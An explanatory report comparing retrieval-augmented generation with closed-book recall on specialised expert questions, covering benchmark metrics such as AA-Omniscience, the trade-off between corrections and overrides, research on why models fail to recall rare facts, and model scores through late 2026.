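# Retrieval augmentation versus closed-book recall on specialised expert questions

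## Two ways to answer an expert question, and what reliable means

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, using billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are adjusted during training on a vast body of text. It can answer a factual question from its weights alone, which researchers call closed-book answering. The facts it can reproduce this way are called its parametric knowledge. The alternative is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents, the corpus, for text relevant to the question and adds it to the prompt before the model answers.

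Retrieving documents often works better than relying on a model's memory. But a search can return the wrong page, and a model that would have answered correctly unaided can replace its answer with something from the retrieved text. Which method is more reliable therefore depends on how much the model can already recall and on how good the documents and the search are. It also depends on what counts as reliable, since a system that gives more right answers may also give more wrong ones.

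### One question, two routes

A doctor might ask what dose of the antibiotic ceftriaxone the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends for an adult with uncomplicated gonorrhoea. From 2010, the CDC recommended a 250 mg injection together with a second antibiotic, azithromycin. In December 2020, *Update to CDC's Treatment Guidelines for Gonococcal Infection, 2020* (St. Cyr, Barbee and colleagues, 2020) dropped the azithromycin and raised the ceftriaxone dose to a single 500 mg injection, or 1 g for people who weigh 150 kg or more. The 500 mg dose was still the first-line treatment in April 2026, according to the NYC Health Department's *New Gonorrhea Treatment Options* (2026), although US regulators had approved two new oral drugs four months earlier. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends 1 g for all adults in its *Updated recommendations for the treatment of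 Neisseria gonorrhoeae, Chlamydia trachomatis* (2024). Official guidelines have therefore given three different doses for the same infection, but only 500 mg correctly answers the doctor's question for most patients.

In closed-book recall, the prompt contains only the question, so the model cannot consult the guideline. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and when it reaches the dose, 500 mg, 250 mg and 1 g all get some probability. Those probabilities depend on the training text, which probably includes ten years of pages written under the 250 mg recommendation as well as newer CDC pages and WHO documents. If the model writes 250 mg, nothing in the sentence marks the figure as out of date. A model whose training text ends before December 2025 also cannot recall the approval of the two new drugs.

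Before a RAG pipeline can answer questions, software splits each document in the corpus into passages, usually a few sentences to a page long, and builds a searchable index of them. When a question arrives, a retriever scores the passages against it and returns the best few. Some systems add a reranker, another model that sorts these passages again more carefully. The software then combines an instruction, the question and the chosen passages into a prompt, and a language model answers from it. The prompt often includes only a few passages. The pipeline in *RAGStress* (2026), a benchmark that damages a document collection and measures the effect on answers, uses the top five. In *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a separate study, the prompt gives the question, then a numbered list of passages, then a request for a short answer.

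For the ceftriaxone question, a good retriever would return something like the dosing text in CDC's *Gonorrhea / Adolescents and Adults*, which gives 500 mg for people under 150 kg and puts the 1 g exception in a footnote. The model then only has to copy the right number. But retrieval can still fail. The corpus may still contain the 2010 guideline, and an old passage about ceftriaxone and gonorrhoea matches the question as well as a new one does. The retriever may return the WHO text instead. The software may also have split the page between the dosing line and its footnote, so that an answer that copies the passage accurately gives a 160 kg patient half the recommended dose.

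### What makes a question specialised

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a closed-book test of 6,000 questions from fields such as law, health and software, intended to be hard enough that only an expert in the field would know the answers. Questions can be that hard for different reasons, and retrieval helps more with some of them than with others.

One of the example questions in AA-Omniscience is which county contained the farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a case the Arkansas Supreme Court decided in 1963. The answer is Faulkner County, which researchers would call a long-tail fact because few documents mention it. Reading the answer off the judgment takes no expertise, so almost all the difficulty for a retrieval system is in finding the judgment.

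Other questions require exact wording, numbers or identifiers, so a good general grasp of the subject is not enough. Jackson and colleagues ask which release of NumPy, a numerical software library, first allowed a certain function to accept an empty list. The answer is 1.5.0, and under their grading instructions, "1.5" is wrong. Much of law also depends on exact wording, because disputes are often about the text of a provision.

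The ceftriaxone question is hard mainly because the answer changed. A model trained before the change cannot recall the new figure, however large its memory, and even a later model's training data contains the old figure many times. AA-Omniscience hardly tests this difficulty, since fewer than 2% of its questions first became answerable in 2025, the year of its release.

For other questions, no document contains the answer, and an expert has to work it out. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 science questions of this kind. Experts with PhDs score 65% on it, and skilled non-experts score 34% even with web search, according to figures listed alongside Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of that benchmark. The gap suggests that access to documents is a poor substitute for knowing how to use them, although people searching the web are not a RAG system. With a small change,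 the drug question would become a question of this kind. If the patient weighs 160 kg and has a urogenital infection, the weight rule points to 1 g of ceftriaxone. But if the patient is also allergic to cephalosporins, the family of antibiotics that includes ceftriaxone, the allergy rules the drug out, and the CDC update offers gentamicin with azithromycin instead. The document contains all of this, but an answer that stops at the weight rule is still wrong and dangerous.

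Parametric knowledge also matters when a model uses retrieval. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that runs its own searches has to understand the context and acronyms in a question before it can search for the right thing.

### The parts of reliability

A model can answer a question correctly, answer it incorrectly, or abstain by declining to answer or saying that it does not know. Accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, does not distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. The difference matters to a doctor, who will check the guideline after an abstention but may not after a confident, wrong answer such as "250 mg".

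Jackson and colleagues therefore count the outcomes separately. Their prompt gives the model no documents or tools and tells it that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model then sorts the answers into correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) and abstained (*a*), where "partially correct" covers answers at the wrong level of detail, such as 25 where the reference answer is 24.8. Three measures follow:

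- Accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- Hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The index is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong. It runs from −100 to 100, and abstentions and partial answers count as zero. Version 1.1 of the test, from October 2026, leaves the hallucination rate unchanged and renames the index the Net Score.

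Two invented models show how far the measures can diverge. Each answers 100 questions, with no partial answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 55 |
| Wrong | 35 | 5 |
| Abstained | 5 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 55% |
| Omniscience Index | 25 | 50 |
| Hallucination rate (wrong ÷ all answers not correct) | 87.5% | 11% |
| Wrong ÷ questions attempted | 37% | 8% |

A is five points more accurate than B, but B gives a seventh as many wrong answers and scores twice as high on the index. Which is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If that penalty is a sixth of the credit for a right answer, A and B tie, and at any higher penalty B is better. The index makes the penalty equal to the credit, but this is a choice, and most people would set the penalty far higher for questions about drug doses.

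The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of its denominator, so it measures what a model does when it lacks the answer. A model that answered 95 questions correctly, got five wrong and never abstained would have a hallucination rate of 100%, though it makes no more errors than B. Other studies divide by the questions attempted or by all the statements in a long answer, so a rate means little unless its denominator is known. Some studies also count a statement as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't support it, even if the statement is true.

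Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the index also has a flaw. A model that abstained on every question would score 0, which would have ranked it fourth out of 36 in their 2025 results. No real model came close to abstaining on every question, but the example shows why accuracy should be reported alongside the index.

An answer is grounded if the document supplied or cited for it supports it, which none of these measures tests. If a system retrieves the 2010 guideline and answers 250 mg, its answer is grounded but wrong today. As Zhou and colleagues write, "a model can be well grounded and still be wrong." If the system answers 500 mg and cites the WHO document, its answer is right but the citation contradicts it. Grounding is still valuable because it lets a reader check the answer against a source, which a closed-book answer doesn't provide.

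### When retrieval helps and when it costs

Retrieval affects accuracy in two opposing ways. A beneficial correction occurs when the model misses a question closed-book but answers it correctly with documents. A harmful override occurs when the model answers a question correctly closed-book but misses it with documents.

Let *K* be closed-book accuracy, *b* the share of closed-book misses that retrieval corrects, and *h* the share of closed-book hits that it overrides. Out of all questions, the misses make up 1 − *K*, so corrections add (1 − *K*)*b*. The hits make up *K*, so overrides take away *Kh*. The change in accuracy is

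(1 − *K*)*b* − *Kh*

and it is positive only when *K* is below *b* / (*b* + *h*). That fraction is the break-even point. Only the ratio between the two rates matters for it: if documents correct a miss three times as readily as they spoil a hit, retrieval pays until closed-book accuracy reaches 75%.

With *b* = 0.30 and *h* = 0.08, values chosen purely for illustration, the break-even is 0.79.

| Closed-book accuracy *K* | Points gained by corrections | Points lost to overrides | Net change |
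|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 18.0 | 3.2 | +14.8 |
| 0.60 | 12.0 | 4.8 | +7.2 |
| 0.79 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 4.5 | 6.8 | −2.3 |

The same documents and search can therefore greatly improve a weak model's accuracy but slightly reduce a strong model's, simply because the strong model has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers that retrieval could turn wrong.

Most published comparisons give only the net change in accuracy, which hides how many answers a system corrects and how many it spoils. *Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical systems that each raise accuracy by three points. One corrects 3% of answers and spoils none. The other corrects 13% but turns another 10% from right to wrong. Working out when to leave an answer alone would help only in the second case.

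They then measured both flows on 25,870 general-knowledge questions. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, first answered closed-book and got 47.4% right. It was then given its draft answer and five Wikipedia passages, and could revise the answer. The researchers tried DPR, which matches passages by meaning, BM25, which matches them by words, and BM25 followed by a reranker. They report corrections and overrides as shares of all questions. Dividing corrections by the share the model got wrong closed-book gives *b*, and dividing overrides by the share it got right gives *h*. The break-even follows from *b* and *h*.

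| Retriever | Corrected (% of all) | Overridden (% of all) | *b* | *h* | Break-even *K* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 9.3 | 3.1 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| BM25 | 10.6 | 3.3 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.74 |
| BM25 with reranker | 13.4 | 3.1 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.80 |

Without retrieval, the model's accuracy was 47.4%, well below every break-even point, and retrieval raised it by 6 to 10 points. Better ranking produced more corrections but hardly reduced overrides, in which the model replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. Some overrides happened even when the search returned a good passage. When asked for the second wife of Henry VIII, the model first answered Anne Boleyn. It then received a passage that confirmed this answer, but changed it to Anne of Cleves, whose name appeared further down in the passage.

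Retrieval need not hurt a stronger model once it passes 80%, because these break-evens may not apply to it. The rates *b* and *h* depend on the model, prompt, corpus and set of questions. The questions that a strong model still misses are likely to be obscure ones, for which the search may fail too, and that would lower *b*. A strong model may also be better at ignoring a useless passage, which would lower *h*. The break-evens also come from general questions with a draft answer already in the prompt, and results may differ for questions about a dosing table or a statute.

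The two rates must also come from the same kind of evidence. Zhou and colleagues measure overrides with passages they edited to support a false answer, and corrections with clean passages. When they told the small model Llama 3 8B to put the documents first, the override rate was 64.5% and the correction rate was 70.4%. Each rate is informative, but a break-even calculated from both would describe a corpus that is false whenever the model is right and true whenever the model is wrong.

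Retrieval sometimes lowers accuracy even when nobody has tampered with the documents. In *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), the model answered 83.7% of questions correctly closed-book and about six percentage points fewer with passages from an ordinary search. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" without documents and "Not enough information" with them. The prompt had told the model to answer only from the context, and when the experimenters supplied true but off-topic passages, it abstained in all 147 runs. The two conditions are not perfectly comparable, since a closed-book prompt cannot include that instruction. Still, much of *h* here seems to result from the prompt, which a developer could easily change.

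The lost answer about Kaepernick was an abstention, which the formula for the change in accuracy counts the same as a false answer. But on a set of a hundred questions, the index falls by one point when a right answer becomes an abstention and by two when it becomes a wrong one. The same instruction can also help by turning a wrong closed-book answer into an abstention, which raises the index by a point but leaves *b* and accuracy unchanged.

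## Why recall from memory fails on rare specialist facts

A closed-book answer can fail for four reasons. The fact may never have appeared in the training text, as with a hospital's private dosing protocol. It may have appeared too rarely for the model to learn it, which could easily be true of the county in *Loveless v. Diehl*. The model may have stored the fact but fail to produce it when asked. Or the fact may have changed since training, so the model recalls an outdated answer.

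A model may get a rare fact wrong because it never stored the fact or because it fails to recall it, and the wrong answers look alike. Letting the model work longer on a question can help it recall a stored fact, but cannot produce one it never stored. Researchers have usually blamed errors about rare facts on missing knowledge. In 2026, however, a group at Google argued that the best models store almost all the facts in the group's test and mainly fail to recall them. Both explanations may be right about different facts.

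### Counting how often a fact appears

To measure the effect of rarity, researchers need to know how often the training text states a fact. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, estimated this with entity linking, in which software matches names in a text to entries in a database. They ran a linker over 2.1 terabytes of training text, then counted the documents that mention both the main entity in each question and the main entity in its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

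The count of relevant documents is rough. Of the 300 counted documents the researchers read, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some relevant information. Even so, accuracy followed the count closely. BLOOM, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when its training text held around ten relevant documents, and over 55% when it held ten thousand. On a second set of questions, people who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on those with the fewest relevant documents, so the rare questions were not simply harder.

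To test whether the documents caused the difference, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice. For the second run, they took 100 trivia questions from each band of document counts and deleted every relevant document, which removed about 30% of the training text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but barely changed on those with few, because the first model had mostly missed those too. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which may explain a little of the drop.

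On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of its size. If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy on these questions, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM.

That figure holds only if nothing but size changes, and training has since improved a great deal. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026), GPT-5.2 correctly answered 91% of questions from the same trivia set, although the marking was slightly more lenient. But most of these questions concern facts that appear in 100 to 100,000 documents, so the score is weak evidence of how well the model recalls the rarest facts.

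A model's recall of obscure facts still depends on its size. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 models of known size on facts ranging from well-known to very obscure, and found that a tenfold increase in parameters raised the share recalled by about 16 percentage points. Among models of the same size, those released in 2026 recalled no measurably larger share than those released in 2023. Better training methods have made small models much better at reasoning, but a model cannot work out a founding date or a co-author's name by reasoning, so it has to store them.

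Collecting more web text does not help much either. Kandpal and colleagues compared five training corpora and found that facts that were rare in one were usually rare in the others.

### How much the weights can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured directly how much models memorise. They invented people with random birth dates, universities, employers and other details that a model could not guess, and trained small models on these people's biographies. Each person's details amount to about 48 bits, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. An exposure is one appearance of a fact during training, whether in a new text or a repeated one.

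In some runs, the useful biographies made up only an eighth of the training text. The rest was filler about other invented people, drawn from a pool of 100 million, most of whom never appeared in the text.

| Training text | Exposures per useful fact | Bits stored per parameter (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Useful facts only | 1,000 | 2 |
| Useful facts only | 100 | 1 |
| Seven-eighths filler | 1,000 | 0.8 |
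| Seven-eighths filler | 600 | 0.7 |
| Seven-eighths filler | 300 | 0.3 |
| Seven-eighths filler | 100 | 0.05 |

A model with a billion parameters could store the details of about 40 million of these people at 2 bits per parameter, or about 20 million at 1 bit. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. If their result carries over from models with at most half a billion parameters, the largest current models have ample capacity for rare facts, but those facts appear too few times in the training data to be learned. The models learned almost nothing about the people in the filler, and many specialist facts are probably in a similar position.

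A model may also need fewer repetitions to store a fact from a site full of reliable information than the same fact from an obscure page. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special marker in front of every useful biography, the loss from filler at 100 exposures shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. A web address could act as such a marker.

A model can also store a text without being able to answer questions about it. In earlier experiments by the same two researchers, models that saw each person described only in the same fixed sentences could complete those sentences but answer almost no questions about the facts in them. When the wording varied, the models could answer the questions. This may be a particular problem for law, since many web pages reproduce a statute word for word and few restate it.

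### Why facts seen once predict errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that training produces false answers even if everything in the training text is true. Their proof concerns base models, which have learned to imitate their training text but have not been trained further as assistants.

1. Take facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. Each question has one right answer, drawn at random from many possible ones, and the training text either gives that answer or says "I don't know". Learning other people's birthdays is no help with a new person's.
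2. Now consider an easier task than answering: sorting statements into true and false, when half are true and half are random errors. Any language model can do this if we count a statement as "true" whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that the share of false statements a model writes is at least about twice its error rate on the sorting task, provided the model is calibrated, which roughly means that its probabilities match the frequencies in the training text.
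3. If a fact is missing from the training text, nothing distinguishes the true statement from the false ones. The model therefore sorts such statements badly and, by step 2, must also write false ones.
4. It remains to estimate how many questions concern missing facts. Alan Turing found a way to do this: count the training examples whose subject appears exactly once. Suppose the text mentions ten birthdays, six of them Einstein's, two of them a second person's and one each for two other people. Two of the ten mentions are of people who appear once, so the chance that the next mention is of somebody new is about 20%.

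The number of facts the model has seen once can therefore be used to estimate how many it has never seen. The model does not have to get the facts it has seen once wrong.

Let *s* be the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once, *N* the number of examples, *E* the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and *δ* the model's miscalibration. With at least 99% probability,

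share of responses that are false ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

For birthdays, *E* is 364. If *s* is 20%, *N* is 100 million and the model is perfectly calibrated, the right-hand side is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, so at least 18% of responses are false. With a million examples, this minimum falls to 8%, and with ten thousand the formula gives no useful minimum. *δ* is the difference between how often high-probability answers occur in the model's output and in the training text. If that difference is five percentage points, the minimum falls from 18% to 13%.

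Specialist questions don't always meet the conditions for this result. It assumes that the facts follow no pattern a model can learn, which is true of the county where a farm in a lawsuit is located but may not be true of doses within a family of drugs. The formula also assumes that users ask about facts in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Specialists probably ask about rare facts more often than that, in which case the error rate would be higher.

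Calibration is the condition developers can most easily change. A model that always said "I don't know" would never be wrong, but it would be a poor imitation of its training text. Further training can make a model decline to answer more often, so the proof does not show that a finished assistant must give false answers. Kalai and colleagues think assistants still guess largely because most tests reward guessing.

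Simulations support both parts of the argument. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), the share of false statements rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen only once in training. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the models less calibrated and, in some cases, halved the share of false statements. The mathematics is less settled. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of the original bound guarantees nothing once the training corpus is large enough relative to the number of possible unseen statements.

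The argument also doesn't explain some familiar errors. An early version, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), notes that article titles usually appear many times, so there is no statistical need for a model to invent them. If a model garbles the title of a widely cited paper, the cause is probably something other than missing data.

### Stored but out of reach

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tests storage and recall separately. One of its examples is the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

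The study counts a fact as *encoded* if the model can reproduce it when the prompt closely resembles the original text. The model receives the source text up to the point where the answer appears, usually about 100 words, and either continues the text or answers a question about what comes next. It passes if it is right more than half the time on at least one of these tasks.

A model *knows* a fact if it can also answer four ordinary questions about it without the source text, getting each right more than half the time. Two are direct, such as where Oasis played its first gig, and two are reverse, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

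Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Starting from 10,000 pages, they used Gemini 2.5 Pro to pick out facts that were hard to guess and would not change over time, write questions about them, and discard ambiguous questions with the help of web search. They tested 13 models, sampling eight answers to each question. The models answered the ordinary questions both with thinking, where a model writes intermediate text before its answer, and without it. The encoding test never allowed thinking, so that a model could not pass by working out the answer.

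The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 25–33%. They failed most often on rare facts. The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results on facts from the most and least viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages.

| | Most viewed | Least viewed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5 |
| Recalled without thinking (% of encoded) | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21 |
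| Recalled with thinking (% of encoded) | 95.9% | 83.4% | 13 |

Reverse questions were also harder. Of the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 recalled 83% when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. Reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when the models could choose from a list of answers, so the models could recognise the link between the two entities even though they often could not produce it.

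Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the definitions. A model counts as encoding a fact if it succeeds at one of two tasks, but counts as knowing it only if it succeeds at four out of four. If only direct questions counted, GPT-5 would fail on about a sixth of the facts it encodes. The long prompt might also let a model infer an answer it has not stored, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess.

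The results with thinking are better evidence that the distinction is real. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they did not encode. If the encoding test measured only the ability to guess from context, this difference would have no obvious explanation.

Storage is still the main problem for smaller models. The smallest version of Google's Gemma 3, with 1 billion parameters, failed to encode 85% of the facts, and the 27-billion-parameter version failed to encode 23%. Kandpal and colleagues tested models from 2022 or earlier and measured only whether answers were right, so they could not have distinguished facts a model had not stored from facts it had stored but could not recall.

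### What brings a stored fact back

Thinking surprisingly helps with questions like these, even though there is nothing to work out. To find out why, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think", repeated to the same length. This meaningless text raised accuracy on hard factual questions from 20.6% to 26.2%, so some of the benefit comes from extra computation alone.

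The content of the thinking matters too. The researchers collected the related facts that the model had written while thinking, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with thinking turned off. The model found the right answer more often than it did with filler of the same length. For example, it correctly named the tenth king of Nepal when the prompt listed the other kings, but named the seventh when the prompt contained filler.

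Recalling false facts while thinking makes a model less likely to answer correctly. When everything the model recalled was true, 41% of its final answers were correct, compared with 26% when at least one recalled fact was false. Some of this difference arises because hard questions lead to both more false recalled facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

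Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers and adjusts its weights accordingly, can also improve recall. In the clearest test, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, 2025) trained a small model, Qwen3 8B, on questions about facts apparently absent from its original training text. They then tested it on different facts that were common in such text but that the model had always missed. Its accuracy rose from 0% to 10.1%. Ordinary training on the same questions and answers raised it to only 1%, so lucky second attempts cannot explain the gain. The model must already have stored most of the facts it could now recall, though it still missed about 90% of those tested.

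Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect with the codes hospitals use for diagnoses, procedures and drugs. On multiple-choice questions about these codes, the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 scored 54%, and DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason, scored 78%. When the prompt told both models to work down the code hierarchy, from chapter to group to individual code, V3 rose to 72% while R1 hardly changed. V3 had evidently stored many codes it could not recall directly.

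Training a model to recall what it knows may help much less with obscure facts, because better recall cannot add much if the weights hold few of the answers. Ma and Hewitt used reinforcement learning to train an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, on trivia questions. Its accuracy on new trivia questions rose from 60% to 70%, but on SimpleQA, a much harder set, it went from 3.5% to 4.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

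### How far a result from Wikipedia carries

Language models are more likely to have stored facts that appear in Wikipedia, because developers value it as training data and other sites copy and paraphrase it. Even the least viewed pages in WikiProfile cover subjects that somebody thought worth an encyclopedia article. Calderon and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other text.

For public specialist material, the evidence is mixed. Medical codes look much like Wikipedia facts, perhaps because many websites repeat the same official lists. Li's questions about little-known researchers suggest the opposite. He asked models for computer scientists' research areas, along with a paper, co-author or other detail linked to them. In his most obscure tier, which includes researchers with 10 to 50 citations, the best models scored about 22–28%, and some of those correct answers were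 lucky guesses. Thinking helped most with moderately obscure facts and stopped helping in this tier, as one would expect if the weights don't contain the answers. However, Li put questions in this tier because Gemini 3.1 Pro and five weaker models had missed them, so the low scores partly reflect how he chose the questions.

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a review by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), reports that models also make errors on rare facts in medicine and law. In one study it describes, open models failed to identify about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt listed the patient's relevant features. Models that do well on bar examination questions often invent answers about local statutes, lower-court procedure and seldom-cited cases. These studies do not show whether the models had never stored the facts or had stored them but failed to recall them. The disease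 study also tests diagnosis, which takes more than recall.

None of these studies measures recall of paywalled articles. Even if a developer has no access to an article, the training text may include its abstract, news reports about it and other papers that cite it. A model could therefore store the main finding but not a dose reported only in one of the article's tables, which is often the kind of detail a specialist needs. A heavily cited trial would probably resemble a Wikipedia fact in how often the training text repeats it, but a minor trial would not.

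In-house documents are the simplest case. If a model was never trained on a firm's unpublished contracts, it cannot have stored their terms. It may still give a plausible answer based on how such contracts usually read.

WikiProfile also deliberately excludes facts that change, so it provides no evidence about them. Good recall of such facts can do harm. A model that learned the old 250 mg dose of ceftriaxone may recall it perfectly, and thinking could make it give the wrong answer more consistently. Thinking might also help if the model has also stored the newer guideline and recalls which came later.

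### What a retrieved passage has to do

If the weights don't contain a fact, the retrieved passage has to state it, but if the model contains the fact and fails to recall it, a passage on the same subject might be enough to prompt recall, even if it doesn't include the answer.

| Why the model misses the question | What better recall can do | What the passage needs to contain |
|---|---|---|
| The fact was never in the training text | Nothing | The answer |
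| The fact appeared too rarely to be stored | Nothing | The answer |
| The fact is stored but not recalled | Recover it | The answer, or related text that cues it |
| The fact has changed | Bring back the old answer, or the new one if it is stored | The current answer and a sign that it is current |

Kandpal and colleagues tested retrieval with GPT-Neo, a family of open models from 2021 and 2022. When they gave the models the part of a Wikipedia page that contained the answer, accuracy rose most on the rarest questions. Giving them three paragraphs from a keyword search also helped, mostly on rare questions. Small, old models like these had probably not stored many of the facts, so the passages most likely supplied them. The experiment cannot prove this, because text that contains the answer may also help a model recall a fact it had stored.

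The encoding test in WikiProfile comes closer to separating the two, because the text stops just before the answer. The strongest models could complete 95–98% of the facts, including many they could not recall from an ordinary question. This shows only that the original text is a good cue for facts the model has stored. A retriever may return a looser match, and Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest that errors in related text could lead the model to a wrong answer.

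The difference matters most when a retrieved passage is incomplete. Suppose a retriever returns the CDC's dosing line for ceftriaxone without the footnote about patients who weigh 150 kg or more. A model that has stored the footnote may recall it and correctly recommend 1 g for a 160 kg patient. If the passage instead comes from a hospital's private protocol, whose missing footnote has a different rule, the same model may fill the gap with the CDC's rule, and the answer will look just as complete.

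## What models can answer from memory today, and what further training adds

In late 2026, the best models can answer about two-thirds of a difficult set of expert questions from memory. A year earlier, none could answer more than 39%. Models differ even more in what they do when they can't answer. Some usually guess, while others almost always decline.

Better recall doesn't help with documents a model has never seen, but a developer can train the model further on a chosen collection of them. In experiments with small models, this training closed much of the gap between answering from memory and answering with the right document in the prompt. It worked less well on questions that also required reasoning.

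### How AA-Omniscience tests recall

AA-Omniscience, the closed-book test with instructions to admit ignorance rather than guess, covers 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics.

Jackson and colleagues used a program built around GPT-5 to write the 6,000 questions from authoritative sources, such as official software documentation. The program then revised or discarded questions that were ambiguous or depended on the wording of one source. For example, a question asking which case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law had many possible answers, so the program narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The researchers also tested the questions on models from several companies and used the results to keep the set difficult.

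Because of this selection, the test is more useful for comparing models and tracking progress than for measuring how much of a specialist's knowledge a model has. A score of 39% does not mean that a model knows 39% of what a specialist knows, because an easier set of questions would have given every model a higher score. The questions are also all in English, and many of the sources come from the US and the UK, so a good score on law is weak evidence that a model knows Brazilian law.

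### One year of scores

When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% of questions correctly but had the best Omniscience Index, 4.8, because it gave fewer wrong answers. Only three of the 36 models had an index above zero. Gemini 3 Pro soon raised the top index to 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

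The table compares some launch results with later ones from Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test. The words in brackets are settings for how much reasoning a model does before it answers. Since the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, any two of the measures determine the others.

| Version and date | Model | Right | Wrong | Index | Wrong ÷ all answers not correct |
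|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, November 2025 | GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | −10 | 81% |
| 1, November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 4.8 | 48% |
| 1, earlier in 2026 | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 37% | 20 | 86% |
| 1, autumn 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 67% | 24% | 43 | 73% |
| 1.1, autumn 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 22% | 46 | 69% |
| 1.1, autumn 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59% | 5% | 54 | 11% |

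Version 1.1 has only 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, then added new questions and corrected faulty ones. It also replaced the model that grades the answers. Most models score lower on the new version, though Fable 5.1 scores slightly higher. The company warns against comparing scores across versions.

Version 1 alone therefore gives the fairest measure of progress. On that version, the best accuracy rose from 39% to 67% in about a year, and the best index rose from 4.8 to 44, a score Artificial Analysis recorded for GPT-6 Astra.

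Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, in November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports that the model scores 65 on a broader index. That index combines nine tests, most of them on other skills such as coding. AA-Omniscience contributes only 15% of it, so the score doesn't show how much the model can recall.

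### Guessing and declining

Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on version 1.1, but it usually guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Its accuracy of 68% and index of 46 imply that it answered about 22% of questions wrongly, which is roughly 70% of those it did not get right. It declined or gave a partly correct answer on about 10% of all questions.

Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest index, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Its accuracy follows from these two figures. If *A* is accuracy, *H* the hallucination rate and *I* the index divided by 100, then *I* = *A* − *H*(1 − *A*), which rearranges to

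*A* = (*I* + *H*) / (1 + *H*)

For Carbon this gives 0.65 / 1.11, or about 59%. Per 100 questions, Carbon gives about nine fewer right answers than Fable 5.1 but about 17 fewer wrong ones. It is therefore the better choice if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about half the benefit of a right one.

Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the Artificial Analysis list, at 4%. Its index is at most 46, because it is not among the top three. The formula then gives an accuracy of about 48% or less, which is at least 20 points below Fable 5.1's. But Argon answers no more than about 4% of all questions incorrectly.

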